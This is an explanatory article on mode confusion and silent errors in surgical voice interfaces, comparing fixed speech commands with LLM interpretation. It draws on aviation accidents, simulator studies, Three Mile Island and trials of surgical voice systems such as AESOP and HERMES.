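# Mode Confusion in Surgical Voice Control: Fixed Speech Commands and Language-Model Interpretation

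## What is mode confusion, and how can a voice interface cause it?

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes that a machine is in one state when it is in another, and acts, or fails to act, on that belief. Programmers ran into the problem in early text editors, and aviation researchers later studied it in airliner cockpits. It arises again with voice control in surgery, where surgeons can now speak to an augmented-reality (AR) headset that draws computer graphics over their view of the patient. Older systems respond only to words from a fixed list. Some newer ones pass the whole spoken sentence to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the LLM selects what the headset should do.

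Suppose a surgeon removing a tumour from the pancreas asks the headset to show the vessels near the tumour. The overlay shows the portal vein, the hepatic artery and the superior mesenteric artery in the right places, but it leaves out the splenic vein, which also runs close to this tumour. Nothing on the display shows that a vessel is missing. A surgeon gave this request as an example of how he or she talks to the system that Javaheri, Ghamarnejad and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLMs Enable Context-Aware Augmented Reality in Surgical Navigation*. The missing vein is hypothetical, and they report no such incident.

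With a fixed list of commands, the same surgeon says "splenic vein", but a suction pump is too loud for the system to recognize the words. Nothing happens, so the surgeon knows at once that the command failed and repeats it more loudly. The delay is frustrating but lasts only a few seconds, and it doesn't mislead the surgeon about what the system is doing.

### Why surgeons want to talk to a headset

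The pancreas lies among large blood vessels, so a surgeon removing part of it needs to know where each vessel runs before cutting. Javaheri and colleagues built their system for open surgery, in which the team works directly in the opened abdomen. The headset loads a 3D model of the patient's own vessels and tumour and uses a marker at the breastbone to keep the model aligned with the body. It can also show CT images and the patient's history. The surgeon needs different parts of the model at different moments. One step might require the tumour, portal vein and vena cava, and another might require four arteries. Leaving everything switched on hides the tissue underneath and can confuse the viewer.

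Surgeons need a way to control all this switching, and conditions at the operating table rule out most options. The surgeon's hands are busy, and sterility limits what they may touch. Four surgeons and a nurse typically stand around the patient, so a floating menu either blocks the view of the operation or ends up behind a colleague, out of reach. Scherl, Männle and colleagues built a gesture-controlled headset system for operations on the parotid, a salivary gland close to the facial nerve (*Augmented reality during parotid surgery*, 2022). Surgeons had to interrupt their work to put down their instruments and gesture, and frequent gesturing tired them, so the group moved to voice commands.

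Surgeons also lack a free hand in robotic surgery, even though they steer the instruments from a console. *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (Park, Gu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the procedure fully occupies the surgeon's hands and visual attention, so looking up a scan means stopping. This leaves speech as more or less the only way to ask for a scan while operating.

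### From sound to function

Every voice interface of this kind begins with a speech recogniser, which turns sound into text. The designs differ in what they do with that text.

In a fixed command list, each word or phrase triggers one function, and words that are not on the list do nothing. Javaheri and colleagues drew up 34 keywords with the help of surgeons. Most are names of anatomical structures, and a few are synonyms, so "cancer" triggers the same function as "tumor".

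An LLM interpreter receives the recognised sentence along with other text, which in the same group's system includes the patient's diagnosis, the distances between structures in the 3D model, surgical guidelines and a list of available functions. The model outputs one or more function calls, which are machine-readable instructions such as show(portal vein). The context is everything other than the current sentence that affects this output. The group used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and gave both interfaces the same recogniser and functions, so any difference between the interfaces comes from how they map text to functions.

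Other designs give language models more of the work. Park and colleagues' system, VISA, has four LLM-based agents. One coordinates the others, which retrieve clinical information, manipulate CT scans and navigate 3D anatomical models inside the surgical video. *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* (2026), which surveys the field before presenting its own system, criticises the published account of VISA for not explaining how it manages the state of the devices it controls. This omission is unfortunate because modes arise from device state.

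### Modes and mode errors

Larry Tesler, who helped develop cut, copy and paste at Xerox in the 1970s, spent much of his career removing modes from software. In *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste*, Tesler (2012) repeats his 1981 definition of a mode as a state of the interface that persists for a while, is not tied to any one object, and serves only to determine how the system interprets what the user types or clicks. With Caps Lock, for example, the same key produces a small or a capital letter depending on a state that the typist set earlier, possibly by accident.

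Jef Raskin, who began Apple's Macintosh project, added the user's attention to the definition of a mode. *Modes*, a DePaul University course page, reproduces his definition, under which an interface is modal for a given gesture if the response depends on the system's current state and the user's attention is elsewhere. By this definition, Caps Lock creates a mode for a typist who returns from a phone call no longer thinking about it, but not for one who has just pressed it to write a heading.

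In both definitions, a mode is a state of a system that changes what the same input does. Fixed speech commands have modes in this sense too. In Javaheri and colleagues' keyword interface, saying only "portal vein" shows the vein if it is hidden and hides it if it is visible. Tesler might not have called that a mode, since the state belongs to one object, but Raskin would have whenever the surgeon was attending to something else. The command "freeze" is a clearer case. It stops the 3D model from following the marker until someone says "marker tracking". A surgeon who forgot about the freeze would see the vessels in an out-of-date position without having said anything wrong.

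A mode error happens when someone acts in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, stresses that the error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that processes the same input differently in different modes. The psychologist Donald Norman included mode errors in a general theory of slips. His *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) describes an experimental text editor with one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. A user who typed the word "edit" as text while the editor was in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript and could not undo the damage. The user had typed the intended word correctly but was mistaken about which mode the editor was in.

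The error is the act, and mode confusion is the false belief behind it. One can occur without the other, as the frozen model shows. Sarter and Woods (1993) made this point about cockpits in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, writing that once a machine can carry out long sequences of tasks by itself, a confused operator can go wrong by failing to intervene. They call the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does "mode awareness".

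An automation surprise is an action by an automated system that its operator did not expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, include the opposite case, in which the crew expects an action and none comes. They also found that crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's odd behaviour and seldom from the displays. A surprise therefore marks the moment when confusion begins to clear up, and the surgeon with the missing splenic vein has not had one.

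### Three ways to lose a vein

At least three different faults could have removed that vein, and the overlay would look the same after each.

The cause could be a speech recognition error. If the surgeon had listed the vessels by name, a burst of noise over the last one would have been enough to make the recogniser pass on only three names. The rest of the system would then have processed the wrong text correctly.

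A surgeon who says "near the tumour" may mean every vessel within a centimetre or two, while the function calls cover only those that touch the tumour. This could be what Norman calls a description error, in which a loosely specified intention leads to the right action on the wrong object. His example is a person who puts the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size. Norman was writing about slips inside one person's head, whereas here a person gives the loose description and a machine interprets it, so this use extends his term slightly.

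It could also be a mode error. Ten minutes earlier, while working elsewhere, the surgeon said to leave the splenic vein out for now. That instruction is still in the context and still affects the interpreter's output, but the surgeon assumes it no longer applies. The same request would have produced four vessels at the start of the operation and now produces three.

A misheard command calls for a better microphone, a description error calls for a more precise request or a question back to the surgeon, and a leftover instruction calls for some way to see or clear the instructions still in force. Only the leftover instruction is strictly mode confusion, but the description error should be studied alongside it because it also gives the surgeon a false belief about what the display contains.

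*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, includes medical systems among those that have had mode-related accidents and incidents. It traces such problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding how the system behaves in it, and predicting what will happen next. A surgeon can learn 34 keywords, and a nurse can tape them to the wall, but nobody can learn or list every context that might change how a language model interprets a sentence.

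### Visible and silent errors

A visible error, like the one the suction pump caused, is easy to notice because either nothing happens or the result is plainly wrong. A silent error, like the missing vein, is a misinterpretation that produces a plausible result and no warning.

Norman's account of how people catch their own slips explains why the difference matters. Catching a slip requires a mechanism that compares what the person expected with what occurred and finds a discrepancy. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong actions because there may be little to draw attention to them. The comparison also has to happen at the right level. Norman describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the wing mirror but asked for the "window" instead, and repeated the request through several frustrating rounds without noticing the wrong word. According to Norman, the driver was monitoring whether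 the word came out properly, and it did. This passenger was puzzled and asked what the driver wanted, whereas a more obliging one would have wound the window down.

The same problem can occur with the headset. The transcript of a request can match the surgeon's words exactly while the function calls omit a vein, so reading the transcript won't reveal the omission.

Free-form speech also weakens the surgeon's expectation of what the overlay will show. A surgeon who says "portal vein" can see whether that vessel appears, but one who asks for the vessels near the tumour may be asking because he or she has not worked out which ones they are, and then has little to compare the overlay with. The overlay shows only part of the anatomy at any time, so a partial picture does not look odd either.

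Keyword errors can also go unnoticed, for example when a recogniser mistakes one artery's name for another's. An LLM interface can alert the user to some errors. Javaheri and colleagues later added a spoken request to rephrase, which plays when the model's response contains none of the defined functions. Whether a user notices an error also depends on what they already know. A surgeon who studied the scans that morning may spot the missing vein immediately. The most important measure is therefore the miss rate, the share of errors that the user does not notice.

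### Fewer errors, or fewer unnoticed ones?

The worry about free speech in the operating room is easy to run together with a general suspicion of LLMs. It helps to split the question into two claims. One is that an LLM interpreter makes fewer errors than a fixed command list. The other is that a larger share of the LLM interpreter's errors goes unnoticed. Both can be true, and what reaches the patient depends on their product:

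unnoticed errors per 100 requests = errors per 100 requests × miss rate

Javaheri and colleagues measured average error rates of 27% for keywords and 6% for the LLM interface. If those figures are accurate and surgeons overlook 5% of keyword errors, a rate chosen purely for illustration, 1.35 errors per 100 requests would go unnoticed. The LLM interface would have the same number of unnoticed errors if surgeons overlooked 22.5% of its mistakes. If they overlooked half, it would have three per 100 requests, more than twice as many as the keyword interface, despite making fewer than a quarter as many errors overall. But if surgeons overlook more than about 22% of keyword errors, the LLM interface would have fewer unnoticed errors even if they never noticed any of its mistakes.

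The two error rates are not fully comparable, because the 27% covers keywords that the system misheard or missed, the 6% covers failures in executing functions, and one free sentence can replace several keywords. Still, the gap is wide, and it supports the claim that the LLM interpreter makes fewer errors. The trial provides no figure for the claim about unnoticed errors. Each task ended when the surgeon said the display was right, so a task could have counted as a success even if the surgeon had overlooked a missing vessel.

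## What did cockpits and control rooms reveal about operators who lose track of the machine?

Unlike the text editor Norman described, airliner automation can change mode without a command from its user. Its core is the flight management system, a set of computers that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing. The system switches modes when a pilot presses a button, but also when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or nears an unsafe speed. The pilot's job becomes largely supervision. Pilots of the Boeing 737-300, the airliner that Sarter and Woods studied, had at least five ways to change altitude and had to know what the aircraft would do next under each.

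### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods first collected pilots' accounts of surprises on real flights and watched other pilots retrain for computerised cockpits. They then designed a simulated flight around the problems they found. Twenty airline pilots volunteered, and each spent about an hour flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 for a living, with an average of about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this kind, and six were about to finish their training on it. An instructor took the other seat and also acted as air traffic control. An observer sat behind them with a sheet listing the ways each pilot might respond.

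The flight mixed routine jobs with rarer events, and in quiet moments the experimenters asked what the aircraft would do next. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine jobs like changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but on seven other tasks, more than 14 pilots fell short.

One of these was an aborted takeoff. Just before the takeoff run, the experimenters asked each pilot how they would stop at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle sets engine thrust, and below 64 knots it pushes the thrust levers towards takeoff power. If a pilot only pulls the levers back at 40 knots, they advance again, so the correct procedure includes disconnecting the autothrottle. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left that step out. When the experimenters asked about it directly, three realised they had left it out and two said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case.

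Sarter and Woods concluded that 65% of the pilots did not know that the autothrottle was controlling thrust. Another 15% knew but had not applied the knowledge. The remaining four pilots answered correctly at once, although one of them thought the step was standard procedure and could not say what would happen without it. Nobody flew this manoeuvre, so the result concerns what pilots said they would do. Some pilots argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted it, because a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to move is unlikely to be ready when they do.

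The pilots also had to explain how they would leave approach mode, in which the autopilot follows radio beams down to the runway, if a controller told them to turn and change altitude because of other traffic. Three methods work, and only three pilots could name them all. Fourteen gave at least one method that would have failed. Six, for instance, expected a second press of the approach button to switch the mode off. That is a reasonable guess, but with another aircraft nearby they would have no time to discover that it was wrong.

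The closest parallel to the surgeon's missing vein came when the experimenters cut off the glideslope, the beam that gives the aircraft its vertical path, at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars disappeared from the main display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time these delays precisely. They concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to alert pilots to a problem. Only about half the pilots could say what losing the signal meant for the aircraft.

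Some pilots also typed in a new target, such as an altitude, without activating a mode that would pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft carried on as before. Five of the six trainees did this, nine times in all, as did two of the 14 experienced pilots, once each. Sarter and Woods thought these pilots were treating the automation like a crewmate. A human colleague who hears a new altitude understands that the aircraft should go there, and roughly how. The researchers also suggested that the layout might be to blame, because the keyboard for entering targets and the buttons for activating modes were on different panels. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the crewmate explanation is right, it should apply even more to a machine that accepts ordinary speech.

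The more experienced and less experienced pilots differed greatly on only three of the tasks. Some pilots left the simulator surprised by gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said. Only five of the 20 could predict both of the main mode indications during the takeoff run. Prediction matters because cockpit displays are crowded, and a pilot who doesn't expect a mode change has little reason to look for one.

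Sarter and Woods designed the flight to provoke trouble and tested 20 volunteers on one type of aircraft, so their percentages do not show how often crews become confused in service. The results do show that gaps in knowledge were common among working pilots and that ordinary flights seldom exposed those gaps.

### Two causes

Sarter and Woods traced the problems to faulty mental models and opaque indications. Pilots had a wrong or incomplete idea of how the automation behaves. The cockpit displayed the name of each active mode, but pilots had to work out for themselves what the mode would do over the next minute of flight, usually when they were busiest. Each cause makes the other worse. Pilots who can't see what the automation is doing have no chance to correct a wrong idea about it, and that wrong idea leaves them unsure which indication to check.

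Two crashes of the Airbus A320, then a new design, put this diagnosis to a harder test than the simulator could.

### Strasbourg: 33 or 3.3

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg in cloud. The captain had worked out that the aircraft should descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 1,000 feet a minute at its speed. It instead descended at 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain less than a minute later. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board.

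The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) explains how the two numbers could be confused. Pilots used one knob on the autopilot panel to set the descent in either of two modes, and the value appeared in the same small window beside it. In flight-path-angle mode, "3.3" meant 3.3 degrees, while in vertical-speed mode, "33" meant 3,300 feet a minute because the display left off the last two zeros. A separate button, some distance away in the middle of the panel, switched between the modes. The letters showing which mode was active were a third the size of the digits.

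The commission of investigation could not establish exactly what the captain did. He may have forgotten to switch modes, or pressed an identical button with a different function next to the knob. He may also have meant to use vertical speed and dialled the number he remembered from the briefing. The commission considered a fault in the panel very improbable but did not rule it out. Only the forgotten or mistaken button press is mode confusion in the strict sense, because a captain who dials the wrong number still knows which mode he is in.

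Whatever started the descent, neither pilot noticed how steep it was, even though the vertical-speed needle had swung to the end of its scale and turned amber. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain saw the speed rising and extended the airbrakes, but apparently did not ask why an aircraft supposedly on a gentle descent was speeding up. Both pilots were preoccupied with their sideways alignment with the approach, because the last turn had left them off course. A ground proximity warning might have alerted them, but Air Inter had not fitted the system to its A320s. According to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) case study of the crash (FAA's *Airbus A320-111*), the airline had originally decided against the system after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms.

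Both of Sarter and Woods's causes apply here. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61, and the flight-path-angle mode was new with this aircraft and seldom used on Air Inter's routes. The indication was also poor enough that the window was changed to show all four digits of a vertical speed. But the commission also described a problem that fits neither cause well. Pilots set the value and started the descent with one continuous movement of one knob, but had to choose the mode in a separate step somewhere else. People under pressure tend to skip steps that don't seem to produce the result, and the aircraft would descend whether or not anyone had chosen the mode, so even a pilot with a sound mental model could skip that step.

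The amber needle was visible and unambiguous, so "opaque" also needs qualifying. The commission used the term "warning potential" for how well a piece of information can alert someone who is attending to something else and misunderstands the situation. A display can show a correct reading and still be nearly useless as a warning to that person.

### Bangalore: a mode change as a side effect

Two years earlier, on 14 February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 had crashed in clear weather on a golf course short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. The pilot flying was on the first of ten checks to qualify as captain. He was steering by hand while a check pilot in the other seat operated the autopilot panel, which still controlled the engines.

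The aircraft began to level off about 600 feet above the ground, at an altitude the check pilot had probably set earlier. The pilot flying wanted to keep descending and asked for a rate of 700 feet a minute. Instead the aircraft entered open descent, a mode in which the engines go to idle and the pilot has to lower the nose to maintain speed. This mode is meant for descending from higher altitudes, not for the last half-minute before landing.

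Sarter and Woods describe three ways into open descent. A pilot can request it by dialling a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. Pulling the speed knob also activates it if the aircraft is in a certain other mode. While the aircraft is levelling off at its target, dialling a lower altitude is enough. This last route is an indirect mode change, a side effect of an action the pilot took for another purpose. Depending on when the pilot makes it, the same turn of the knob can be harmless or can idle the engines.

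The reason the mode changed at Bangalore is still uncertain. In *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN*, Bhat (1990), the judge who led the inquiry, found that the cause could not be identified. But the Indian government thought that the check pilot had most probably reached for the wrong one of two neighbouring knobs and set an altitude of 700 feet when he meant to set a descent rate of 700 feet a minute. Nobody could check this because the flight recorder had not stored the panel settings.

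The sequence after the change is clearer. The FAA's case study of the accident, *Airbus A320-231*, gives these times from the flight recorder. The target speed was 132 knots.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 35 | The aircraft enters open descent and the engines go towards idle |
| 24 | The check pilot remarks that they are in idle open descent; speed is 125 knots |
| 23 | The pilot flying switches off his flight director |
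| 17 | The check pilot points out that his own flight director is still on |
| 14 | Speed is 118 knots |
| 7 | Speed is 106 knots; the pilot flying pushes the thrust levers forward, just after automatic protection has called for full power |

Each pilot's display has its own flight director, which draws guidance bars on it. Switching off both flight directors would have returned the engines to normal speed control, but switching off only one removed the bars from that display and left the engines at idle. Once full power was commanded, the engines needed about eight seconds to deliver it.

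Sarter and Woods wrote that the crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late to recover. They cited a magazine article from June 1990, months before the inquiry finished, and the recorder puts the discovery at 24 seconds before impact. The check pilot therefore knew the name of the mode while there was still time to push the levers forward. Neither man mentioned the speed, and Bhat concluded that they spent those seconds trying to find out why the aircraft was in open descent.

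The mode indication was therefore clear enough for a pilot to read it aloud within 11 seconds. The crew failed to connect the mode's name to its consequences, which points to a flawed mental model, as does their incomplete handling of the flight directors. The feedback was also partly to blame. The A320's thrust levers stay still while the computer changes the power, so a pilot can't feel from them that the engines have gone to idle.

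*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* describes the status of a complex machine as a list of the active modes of all its parts. This helps describe the situation the Bangalore crew faced. Flying by hand was normal on a visual approach, and the rules did not forbid leaving the flight directors on. Open descent is an ordinary mode at higher altitudes. The danger came from the combination, which no single label on the display indicated.

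The crew of a Boeing 777 made a similar error in July 2013, when Asiana Airlines Flight 214 struck the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot flying had selected a mode that made the aircraft start climbing toward the higher altitude set on the panel. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode, in which it no longer controlled airspeed, and nobody in the cockpit noticed. The board's main finding was that the crew had mismanaged and poorly monitored the approach. It also found that the automation's complexity, and its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and the airline's training, made a mode error more likely.

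### The light at Three Mile Island

Control-room indicators can mislead operators about the state of a machine. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as it should have to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system, but then failed to close. The valve's light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. But the light went out when the control system sent the electrical command to close, whether or not the valve actually closed.

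Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone shut a backup valve, and part of the reactor core melted. Other instruments showed signs of the problem, including a high temperature in the pipe beyond the relief valve, but the operators knew that this valve had been leaking before the accident and attributed the reading to that leak. They also cut back the emergency cooling water because a gauge reading led them to think the system was too full.

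The light helped give the operators a false belief about the state of the machine, but this was not mode confusion as defined here, because the stuck valve did not change what any control did. A voice interface could have the same flaw if it announced that the vessels were on display as soon as it issued the function call, without checking the overlay.

More recent work on control rooms has tried to turn such disagreements between people and machines into numbers. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, writes about chemical plants and similar processes, and counts mode confusion among the conflicts that arise when an operator and an automated system interpret a situation differently. Wen proposes measuring the gap between them as a distance, d, and calculating the risk from it:

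R = P × S, where S = eᵈ − 1

P is the probability of a conflict, and S is its severity. Both are zero when the operator and the system agree, and both rise as the operator and the system disagree more. Wen proposes this as a framework and reports no trial with operators.

The formula gives a sensible answer for Strasbourg, where the autopilot's target descent rate differed from the one the captain expected by more than 2,000 feet a minute. But because it compares a person's belief with a machine's signal, it is not useful when both are wrong, as they were at Three Mile Island. The panel light indicated that the valve was closed, and the operators believed it was. If the light counts as the system's observation, the difference was zero, and so was the calculated risk, while the reactor was losing its water.

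### Is "mode confusion" just a label?

Mode confusion can be a circular explanation for an accident. After a crash, investigators know which mode the aircraft was in and what the crew should have done. If the crew did something else, it is easy to say that they were confused about the mode. But when the pilots have died, investigators can't ask them what they believed, and calling them confused may only restate the fact that they didn't respond, without explaining why.

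The way these two cases have been retold gives the objection some force. The Strasbourg commission wrote that it was "totally unable" to show a direct causal link between the layout of the controls and the crash. It concluded only that the design could have contributed, according to the text reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, an accident database. The FAA calls the confusion between the two displays highly probable. By 2008, an FAA-funded research website stated that the report had found that the crew believed the autopilot was in another mode. Similarly, Bhat could not identify why the mode changed in the Bangalore case, yet Sarter and Woods wrote without qualification that the pilot had unknowingly put the aircraft into open descent.

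Sarter and Woods described "situation awareness", the broader term that includes mode awareness, as just a label for a variety of mental activities, such as directing attention and keeping track of several influences at once. They saw little point in looking for a better definition.

Simulator experiments provide evidence of mode confusion without anyone having to reconstruct the automation's state from accident reports. In some, experimenters knew the state beforehand and asked pilots what the automation would do before anything had gone wrong. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes a 1995 experiment in which researchers made the vertical mode of a simulated aircraft change without any command from the crew, while the display announced each change in the normal way. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

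So the objection undermines confident stories about particular crashes, but not the general claim. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission took much the same position in 1993. It could not prove what had happened in that cockpit, but it judged the design on the wider record, noting that many errors of this type occurred in A320 training and that a few cases in service had become dangerous.

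### Later research and practice

Airlines and regulators responded mainly with procedures and training, and later with design rules. Pilots learned to call out every mode change and to scan the mode display regularly, even when they had pressed nothing, because many changes happen automatically. In 2006 the United States introduced its first new certification standard for autopilot systems since 1964, harmonised with Europe's. Under the new standard, manufacturers should consider known sources of confusion, such as knobs that feel alike.

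The problem shrank less than hoped. Rosenkrans reports that a typical airliner of the 2000s had about 25 modes for thrust, direction and vertical path. Boeing's displays briefly drew a green box around each new mode, but the company's researchers still found that 30 to 40% of the changes went undetected. Most mode changes are ones the crew wants, so this figure is not a miss rate. It does suggest that trained people can often overlook a small visual signal, even when their job includes looking for it.

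Incident reports from the same period describe more mundane events than the crashes. In one, the first officer of a DC-9 accidentally disengaged altitude hold while cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe. Light turbulence masked the slow climb until an alarm went off. In another, turbulence from a preceding aircraft switched a 737's guidance out of the mode that held its heading. The crew flew about 70 degrees past their assigned direction before a controller corrected them. Neither crew discovered the mode change from the mode display.

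Immanuel Barshi, a NASA researcher and qualified airline pilot, still described automation surprises as a current problem in autumn 2024. Barshi (2024) argues in *In, On, and Out of the Loop* that a supervisor who may have to take over at short notice needs to know the machine's current state, its next state and when the change is due. He borrows Sidney Dekker and David Woods's description of the worst kind of automation as "strong, silent, and wrong". In his view, designers cannot prevent a machine from ever being wrong, but they can at least stop it from being silent. For operators, he recommends thorough training and "proper paranoia", the habit of expecting even a very reliable system to go wrong at any minute.

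## How do fixed speech commands fail, and which failures does the surgeon notice?

A fixed-command system can miss a word, run the wrong command, or run one that nobody gave. A missed word is a visible error, so Barshi's complaint about silent machines hardly seems to apply to it. The other two failures can be harder to see.

### Matching a sound to a list

The principle is easiest to follow in an old system, the voice control that Britain's Royal Aerospace Establishment tested in the 1980s on its BAC 1-11 research airliner. Cooke (1990) explains in *RAE Bedford's Experience of Using Direct Voice Input (DVI) in the Cockpit* that pilots recorded each word on the list and the recogniser stored the recording as a template. In flight, it compared every new sound with the templates, picked the closest match and gave that match a score.

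Recognisers of this kind normally have an acceptance threshold too, a minimum score for running a command. If k is the best match, s(k) its score and θ the threshold, the rule is:

run command k if s(k) ≥ θ; otherwise do nothing

The score measures only how well a sound fits a template, not what the speaker meant or whether the speaker was talking to the machine, so the rule can fail in three ways. In a rejection, the surgeon gives a valid command but no template fits well enough, and nothing runs. In a substitution, the wrong template fits best and passes the threshold, so the wrong command runs. In a false activation, background talk or noise passes the threshold and triggers a command that nobody gave.

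Moving the threshold reduces some of these failures but increases others. The scores below are invented examples for a camera that responds to words such as "left", "back" and "in".

| What the microphone picks up | Best match | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon says "left" over some noise | "left", 0.70 | Camera moves left, as intended | Rejection |
| Surgeon mumbles "left" through a mask | "back", 0.65 | Substitution: camera moves back | Rejection |
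| Nurse says "she's coming in" | "in", 0.75 | False activation: camera moves in | Nothing happens, as it should |

The stricter threshold blocks both unwanted movements, but it also rejects a command that the recogniser had matched correctly. Surgeons then see fewer wrong actions but have to repeat themselves more often. A strict threshold doesn't help when the wrong template fits very well. "Fix" and "six" were easy to confuse in the BAC 1-11, and Cooke's last resort was to replace "fix" with "plot".

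Newer systems apply the same idea to text. *Voice control interface for surgical robot assistants* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2024) describes a robot arm that holds tissue for the surgeon and has seven commands. The system compares a transcript of the surgeon's speech with each command by calculating the word error rate, which is the number of words that must be changed, added or removed to make the two match, divided by the number of words in the command. The system runs the command with the lowest rate, provided that rate is below a threshold.

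Applying this rule by hand reveals two weaknesses. "Pull more" and "pull less" differ by only one word, so the transcript "pull moor" has an error rate of 0.5 against both, and the rule can't tell which command the surgeon meant. Because "stop" is a single word, repeating it as "stop, stop" gives an error rate of 1, the same as saying an unrelated word. Davila and colleagues report neither failure. In their test, two people said each command 30 times, and the system recognised most of the commands well.

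The second case matters because a robot that is already pulling keeps pulling if the system rejects "stop". Even when the system recognised "stop", the robot took 1.29 seconds on average to respond.

### AESOP and HERMES

Surgeons were already steering machines with fixed speech commands in the 1990s. AESOP, a robotic arm made by Computer Motion, holds the laparoscope, the rod-shaped camera used in keyhole surgery. In *Laparoscopic visual field*, Allaf, Jackman and colleagues (1998) asked five surgeons to steer the camera around a course shaped like a baseball diamond inside a training model, first with a foot pedal and then by voice. Each surgeon had trained the speech recogniser by saying each of 23 words six times.

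On the first day, a lap took 97 seconds by voice and 43 by pedal. The recogniser missed or mistook a command 4.8 times per lap on average. But voice control was more precise, with surgeons overshooting a base 1.4 times per lap, against 3.2 times with the pedal. Allaf and colleagues thought this might be because the voice system could move the camera either continuously until the surgeon said stop or by one small step per command. The small steps were slower but seemed more precise. Errors also did less harm in step mode, since a missed command leaves the camera where it is.

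Some words failed far more often than others. In *Effect of voice training for reducing misrecognition with use of AESOP3000*, Ishikawa, Mikoshiba and colleagues (2010) tested a later model and measured misrecognition rates of 25.1% for "left" and 23.9% for "back", but only 4.3% for "right". When they recorded the voice samples again with adjusted pronunciation, the rates fell to 13.1% for "left" and 8.3% for "back". In *The AESOP robot system in laparoscopic surgery*, a randomised study of 240 patients by Kraft, Jäger and colleagues, operations with the robot took longer and needed more commands and manual camera corrections than those with human assistants.

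HERMES, from the same company, extended voice control to other equipment in the room, including the light source and the insufflator, which inflates the abdomen with gas. *Results of a randomized trial of HERMES-assisted vs non-HERMES-assisted laparoscopic antireflux surgery* (Luketich, Fernando and colleagues, 2002) covered 30 operations. Surgeons asked the nurse for an average of 15.3 adjustments per operation without HERMES and 0.33 with it. The trial, funded by Computer Motion, did not measure recognition errors.

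*Utility of a voice-activated system in minimally invasive surgery* (2005) reports that HERMES correctly interpreted all 586 commands given over 30 operations. This result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%, which would still be excellent. But one surgeon gave all the commands, and the study was designed mainly to record where the nurse was when each command came.

None of these results separates rejections from substitutions. *Integrated operation systems and voice recognition in minimally invasive surgery* (Perrakis, Hohenberger and Horbach, 2012) counted repeated commands separately from wrong actions. Seventy-four surgeons, technicians and beginners used two commercial voice systems to adjust the operating table, gas pressure, video recorder and light source. The tests took place in working operating rooms, with the usual noise but no patient.

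With the better system, from Siemens, surgeons repeated 2.4 commands on average, and nobody triggered a wrong action. With the other, Karl Storz's OR1, surgeons repeated 14.7 commands on average, and the system made nine functional errors for beginners, six for surgeons and two for technical staff. Perrakis and colleagues label these error figures as means, but their breakdowns by experience, sex and native language each add up to 17, so the figures are almost certainly totals.

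If so, rejections were far more common than wrong actions even on the worse system. Surgeons repeated commands least on average of the three groups, and even at their average, all 74 people together would have repeated more than 1,000 commands, against 17 wrong actions, a ratio of over 60 to one. This is good evidence that most failures of a fixed list are visible. It doesn't show that people would have noticed the 17 wrong actions, because the test specified in advance which action each person should perform.

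### Forty commands in a real operation

The number of rejections depends heavily on noise. Scherl and colleagues put their parotid headset, a HoloLens 1, in a hearing-test cubicle and played it recorded commands at 65 decibels. In silence it recognised all of them. Under recorded operating-room noise above 60 decibels, it recognised fewer than 40%. A suction pump alone interfered much less than this mixture of voices and machines, and the headset still recognised 90% of commands with pump noise above 52 decibels.

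Scherl and colleagues also tried the headset during real operations, where the median noise level was 56.9 decibels. An experimenter stood behind the surgeon, wore the headset and spoke the commands at whatever volume felt natural. The headset recognised 15 of the 40 commands. In the cubicle, with similar noise and recorded commands played at a fixed volume, it recognised two of 40. They attribute the difference to people raising their voices without realising it.

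At that success rate, and if attempts were independent, a surgeon would need an average of 2.7 attempts per command, and about a quarter of commands would still fail after three tries. Errors like these are easy to notice, but a surgeon would soon give up on the system. The HoloLens 1 dates from 2016, and speech recognition has improved greatly since, so the rates are a poor guide to current headsets. The study logged only correct recognitions, so some of the 25 failures could have been substitutions.

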